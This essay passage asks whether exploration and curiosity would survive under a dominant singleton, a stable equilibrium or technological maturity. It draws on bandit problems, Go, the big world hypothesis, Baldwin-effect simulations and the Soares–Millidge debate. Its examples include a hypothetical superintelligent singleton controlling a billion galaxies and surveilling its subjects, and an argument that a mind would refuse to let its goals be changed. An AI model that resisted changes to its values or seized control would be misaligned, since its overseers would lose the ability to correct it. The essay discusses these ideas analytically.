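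The economy would look more like a game if technology were complete and nobody could seize anyone else's territory. Rivals would then compete only for shares of a fixed total, using a known list of moves. Many of these contests might resemble Blotto more than chess, since rivals would still have to guess how the others had divided their resources. But such guessing can settle into a stable mix of strategies with nothing new to learn, as in the hawk-dove game.

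Powerful agents would also search far better than bacteria. Eleven populations have failed to use the citrate in their flasks, which a competent chemist would easily have identified. Such agents might create niches quickly at first and then run out of them sooner. With similar tools and plenty of time to prepare, they could end up like correspondence players, who can rarely surprise one another. The Go results are a reason to be cautious even about this comparison, because several highly skilled programs shared a weakness. Agents trained in similar ways could also share weaknesses, and one that looked for them might upset a contest that the others thought was settled.

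## How much exploration would remain under each ending

Exploration can still be useful after an environment stops changing. Researchers found the weakness in the strongest Go programs only because they kept looking after the game seemed settled. People on all sides of the debate about endless change tend to assume otherwise, and the bandit results seem to support them, because the share of time worth spending on exploration falls to zero when payoffs are fixed. But the player in that problem has only a few arms to choose from and remembers every pull, and few real competitors are in that position.

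### Three reasons to explore

One reason to explore is to beat rivals. A chess player gains from preparing a surprising opening because the opponent isn't ready for it. Another reason is to learn about nature. A farmer who finds a better seed would get a bigger harvest even if there were no other farmers. A third reason is to catch surprises early, as when a bank searches its accounts for fraud or a city tests its drinking water.

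Watching for surprises remains worthwhile for longer than other exploration as the world settles down. Suppose that each check uses 1 unit of resources, that trouble starts with probability h in each period, and that it does d units of damage per period until someone notices. Checking every n periods uses 1/n units per period. Trouble goes unnoticed for about n/2 periods on average, which adds h × d × n/2 to the cost. The total is smallest when

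n = √(2 / (h × d)).

If d is 1 and h is 0.01, the best policy is to check about every 14 periods. If h falls to 0.0001, the best interval is about 141 periods. So when trouble becomes a hundred times rarer, checks should become only ten times rarer, whereas in the earlier search example, spending on search fell in direct proportion to h. Frequent checks also make sense when trouble is very unlikely but could be disastrous. With h at one in a million and d at 10,000, the best interval is again about 14 periods.

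The three endings take away different reasons to explore:

| Ending | Beating rivals | Learning about nature | Watching for surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant actor | stops | continues until technology is mature | continues, mainly against defectors and disasters |
| Stable equilibrium | stops for known strategies | continues, and may upset the equilibrium | continues, mainly against invaders |
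| Technological maturity | continues with known technology | continues only for local facts | continues |

### Exploration by a singleton

A singleton has nobody to beat, but it may have more to gain from studying nature than any competitor does, because it can apply each discovery to everything it controls and no rival will copy or counter it. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a deliberately simplified example. A superintelligence controls a billion galaxies and wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it spends a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible one. Once further improvements become negligible, it turns the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and never tries anything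 else.

This exploration would far exceed all that humans have ever done, but it would use only a billionth of the agent's resources and then end. An agent this large would also search for very small gains. A one-in-a-thousand chance of improving the use of a billion galaxies by one part in a million is worth one galaxy on average.

The plan works only if the agent correctly judges when to stop. If it stops too soon, there are no rivals to overtake it, and Bostrom pointed out that this safeguard would be missing. Suppose each government has a 10% chance per century of trying some neglected idea. The chance that at least one government tries it in a given century is 99.997% if there are 100 independent governments, but only 10% if there is one.

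Bostrom suggested that a superintelligent singleton might increase its internal diversity by using evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants and keep the best. He also warned against assuming that a singleton would be as rigid and unimaginative as a large bureaucracy. But a singleton's experiments change nothing unless it acts on the results, whereas a state that ignores its neighbours' successes may not survive. Variety and new ideas could also threaten the singleton's security and goals, so one that put security first might keep its subjects under close surveillance and make very few discoveries.

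### Exploration at an equilibrium

At a stable equilibrium, no known strategy is worth switching to, but research into nature can still be worthwhile, especially if it makes a new strategy possible. If nothing useful remains to be learned about nature, competitors still have to watch for invaders. How closely they should watch depends on how likely an invader is to succeed. If newcomers' chances were as small as the lowest invasion probabilities in Mahadevan and Fisher's models, an established competitor would lose almost nothing by ignoring them.

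Indirect invasions, like those García and van Veelen found in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, are harder to guard against, because unconditional cooperators look just like tit-for-tat players. To tell them apart, a player has to defect once on purpose and then go back to cooperating.

With the payoffs from García and van Veelen's simulations, a player who tests a tit-for-tat player loses 1.25 points on average. The tester gets 4 points in the round of the test and 0 in the next, instead of 3 in each, and the next round has a 75% chance of taking place. Testing an unconditional cooperator gains the tester 1 point. A player who can't tell the two types apart therefore gains from testing only if unconditional cooperators make up more than 56% of the population, which is also the share at which defectors can invade.

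Regular tests would protect the equilibrium as a ruler's drills would, because an unconditional cooperator loses 3 points in each test and a tit-for-tat player loses only 2.25. But no individual gains from testing until it is too late, so the group would have to support the testing, as taxpayers pay for fraud inspectors.

### Exploration after technology is mature

Once technology is mature and nobody can discover a better way to build a bridge, much of the remaining exploration might be scouting. Competitors with complete knowledge of physics and engineering would still have to find out which bridges are rusting, where the ore is, what a particular customer wants, and which partner is about to go bankrupt. They could also keep gaining from information about one another's plans and resources.

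Even this exploration would end if agents could learn every useful local fact once and remember it. The big world hypothesis, which reinforcement learning researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out in a 2024 paper, suggests why they might never manage to. According to a summary of an earlier talk by Javed in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), it holds that, for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent then can't represent the best way of acting, even with infinite data. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) explains that such an agent must keep taking in new information and discarding old. It may therefore have to relearn facts that never changed.

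Suppose a trader works in 1,000 villages, each with a best-selling product that never changes. The trader stays in each village for 50 days, then moves to another at random, and can remember what sells in only 20 villages. In any other village, it takes 5 days of trials to find out. The share of time the trader spends exploring is then

(1 − villages remembered / all villages) × days of trials / days per stay.

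This comes to about 10%, and it never falls. A trader who could remember all 1,000 villages would eventually have no need to explore.

Anna Koop's *Investigating Experience* (2008) demonstrated the same effect in a small simulation. An agent wandered at random among 20 positions, ten in a black region and ten in a white one. It could look to see which colour it was in, and had to predict how likely it was to see black while storing only one number. The best fixed prediction, 50%, gave an average loss of 0.69 (lower is better). Agents that kept adjusting their prediction had a loss of 0.10 when they looked on 80% of steps, and 0.45 when they looked on 20%. A loss of 0.10 is about what an agent would get by always giving the right colour a 90% chance. Agents that adjusted too sharply did worse than the fixed prediction.

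*On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) reported the same advantage in Go. In Koop's account, one program learned a single fixed way of evaluating positions on a 5 × 5 board. A second program started each game knowing nothing and relearned from each position it reached. The second program won most of the games, although it spent less time learning overall.

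These results depend on the memory limit, since an agent with enough memory could have learned the layout of the black and white regions. Koop also chose how often the agents looked, so the simulation shows that continuing to learn helps, but it doesn't measure how much an agent should give up to get information. An agent in a big world can keep learning without exploring if information arrives whatever it does.

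Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, tried to show that every agent faces this limit, however large it grows. They treated an agent as a finite pattern inside an unlimited computation, like a machine built from cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. Such an agent can't produce every possible sequence of behaviour. They then gave it the goal of maximising what they call interactivity, which is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. They proved that an agent with this goal does worse if it stops learning.

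The proof is less general than it sounds, because this goal nearly guarantees the result. For learning agents, interactivity measures how much better a predictor does if it keeps learning than if it stops, so an agent whose predictor stops learning scores zero by definition. An agent that already knows how to achieve a different goal may lose nothing if it stops learning. Still, the experiments suggest that an agent that values learning for its own sake could find things to learn in an otherwise empty world. The agents observed only their own actions, and some kept generating new patterns to predict.

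#### Rivals built from the same matter

An agent may be less likely to outgrow its rivals than any other part of the world. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about the company they founded to build continually learning agents, Sutton calls the hypothesis obvious because the world contains many other agents.

Memory limits support Sutton's point. An agent that stored a complete description of a rival with as much memory as its own would have no room for anything else. Describing ten such rivals would take ten times its memory. Building more memory doesn't help if rivals use the same materials to build more too. It does help an agent describe nature, because a planet doesn't gain ore deposits when an agent gains memory.

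Nature is still hard to record in full, because memory takes up matter too. If recording the state of one atom takes 100 atoms, a civilisation would have to turn about 99% of its world into memory to describe the rest completely.

But an agent rarely needs a complete description. In the hawk-dove game, it only needs to know what share of its opponents fight. An agent whose rivals are copies of itself may be able to predict them by working out what it would do. The big world hypothesis therefore matters most when rivals behave in patterns too complicated to store. Rivals have a reason to behave this way, because whoever can predict them can exploit them, as the parasites did in Seoane and Solé's simulation.

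### What happens when learning stops paying

If learning stops being useful, agents may eventually lose the ability to learn. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that behaviour animals first have to learn could later become innate, an idea now known as the Baldwin effect.

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Hinton and Nowlan simulated organisms that each had a neural network with 20 connections. The network was useful only if all 20 were right. Each gene set one connection correctly, set it wrongly, or left it open for the organism to find by guessing. Without learning, evolution would have had to hit on one combination in about a million. An organism with ten correct genes and ten open ones had about a 62% chance of finding the right settings within its 1,000 guesses. Organisms that needed fewer guesses had more offspring on average, so correct genes spread.

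Selection did little to remove the last few open genes. An organism with one open gene and 19 correct ones needs two guesses on average, so its fitness is only about 0.2% lower than if every connection were innate.

In *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017), Fontanari and Santos argued that the original simulation had shown only that selection favours learning. They reran it until every organism had the same genes. All 20 connections became innately correct in 16.7% of runs, after 2,026 generations on average. Without learning, this would have happened in about one run in ten million. Even with learning, at least one connection never became innately correct in five out of six runs. The model had no mutation, so a gene that died out could not return.

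Other simulations also suggest that flexibility is more likely to last if it doesn't reduce fitness. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV* examines plasticity, an organism's ability to develop or behave differently in different conditions, after a single change to a new, constant environment. Selection replaced plasticity with fixed traits only when plasticity itself reduced fitness. Even then, the replacement would probably take hundreds of generations, and few habitats stay constant that long. In the simulations in *Emergence of phenotypic plasticity through epigenetic mechanisms*, when plasticity didn't reduce fitness, its level settled above zero even in a constant environment.

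An ability can also decay from disuse. *Phenotypic plasticity explains apparent reverse evolution of fat synthesis in parasitic wasps* describes a simulated genetic switch that turned off fat production when food was fatty. When food was always fatty, mutations soon damaged the switch, even though keeping it had no disadvantage.

Whether fixed behaviour beats learning depends on how reliable each one is. Suppose an animal that always makes the same choice is right with probability f, while one that follows its own experience is right with probability r. Learning is worthwhile only if r exceeds f by enough to outweigh the drawbacks of learning. If the best choice never changes and the animal is born making it, f is 1 and learning can't do better. If f is 0.5, learning is useful when r is 0.9 but not when r is also 0.5.

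Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens paired an unpleasant taste with a colour or a smell for dozens of generations of fruit flies, as the review *Origins of Knowledge* describes. Their results supported the hypothesis that the reliability of associations in a species' past shapes what it learns.

A drive to learn could disappear quickly among agents that reproduce by copying themselves. If the drive used 1% of an agent's resources for no return, agents without it would make about 1% more copies. At that rate, they would go from 1% to 99% of the population in about 920 generations, or two and a half years if they copied themselves once a day.

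Losing flexibility is dangerous if conditions change again. *Loss of transcriptional plasticity but sustained adaptive capacity* describes tiny crustaceans called copepods that had adapted to warm, acidic seawater and lost some of their ability to adjust their gene activity. When food was scarce, their survival was 70% lower than that of copepods from ordinary seawater, and they produced 67% fewer eggs. Lost flexibility may not be the only reason, since living in warm, acidic water may also use more energy. A civilisation could reduce this danger by storing copies of agents that can still learn, but it would have to notice when it needed them.

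### Exploring without curiosity

Even if exploration remains useful, the agents that do it may not be curious. In a 2025 talk, Beren Millidge described play and curiosity as simple drives that make learners explore. Nate Soares argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that a mind can explore without having a drive to explore or valuing exploration for its own sake. A capable mind has to investigate surprises, but it can do so because the answers are useful. Similarly, a robot sent to fetch coffee can avoid walking in front of a truck without fearing death, because it can't fetch the coffee if the truck hits it.

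Such a mind could decide what to investigate by calculating the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do with the information than without it. Suppose an odd patch of soil has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hiding treasure worth 5,000 units. Digging there is worth 5 units on average, so the mind should dig only if digging uses fewer than 5 units.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* argues that a mind could study which kinds of oddity had mattered in the past and set aside time for similar ones, in reply to the objection that nobody can estimate the benefit of looking into something for no particular reason. The mind might do this better than people do, because human curiosity evolved long before science. For example, students often find the mathematics of lightning more boring than stories about Thor, although the mathematics is much more useful.

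A population can also explore even if none of its members are curious. Gwern, in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, points out that kittens have to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into a kitten. Robot cats could start with an expert's skills and pool everything they learned. Each could act on one theory until it succeeded or failed, while the population tested many. Lenski's bacteria explored in a similar way, and one population evolved the ability to eat citrate.

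Millidge's case for lasting drives and values depends on limited computation. He applied it mainly to cooperation. Agents can't work out every time whether betrayal would benefit them, so they follow simple rules, such as not stealing. The argument extends to exploration, where exact calculation also soon becomes impossible. An agent with ten options, each with two possible outcomes, faces 20 possibilities at every step and about 10²⁶ possible sequences over 20 steps. Millidge accepts that agents with enough computing power might calculate everything and not need such rules. The big world hypothesis suggests that they may never have enough, at least when dealing with rivals of similar size.

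Some of Millidge's critics reply that a shortcut doesn't have to be a drive. People follow many rules of thumb and drop them when they stop working. Lai and Robbins's bandit rule is a shortcut that makes players return to neglected arms, and they can follow it without any interest in the arms. Limited computation is therefore good evidence that agents will keep using shortcuts, but weak evidence that they will stay curious.

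A stronger argument for curiosity is that agents may need it to become capable in the first place, because an agent that can't yet estimate the value of information can't use such estimates to decide what to learn. A commenter on Soares's post argues that curiosity drives are a very effective way to improve a learner, so powerful minds will have them by default. But Gwern notes that artificial learners do surprisingly well by occasionally acting at random, and can also learn from records of what people have tried.

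Agents that start out curious may not stay curious. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* argues that an AI with a curiosity drive might replace that drive with a more efficient calculation. It also argues that a mind that wanted only titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wanted happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, a mind that valued discovery for its own sake would refuse to stop valuing it. But if its rivals didn't value discovery this way, they might outcompete it if it refused.

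To show that competition preserves curiosity, Millidge would need evidence that very capable agents still depend on shortcuts, and that a lasting interest in new things works better than rules they can drop. His critics would need to show that calculation finds more useful information than a curiosity drive does with the same computing power, and that curious agents would either switch to calculation or lose to agents that had.

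If the critics are right, lasting change would preserve exploration but not curiosity, so endless rivalry would not answer Bostrom's worry about a future without play. Curiosity might be safest under a singleton that happened to value it, because no rival could gain an advantage while the singleton used resources on being curious.
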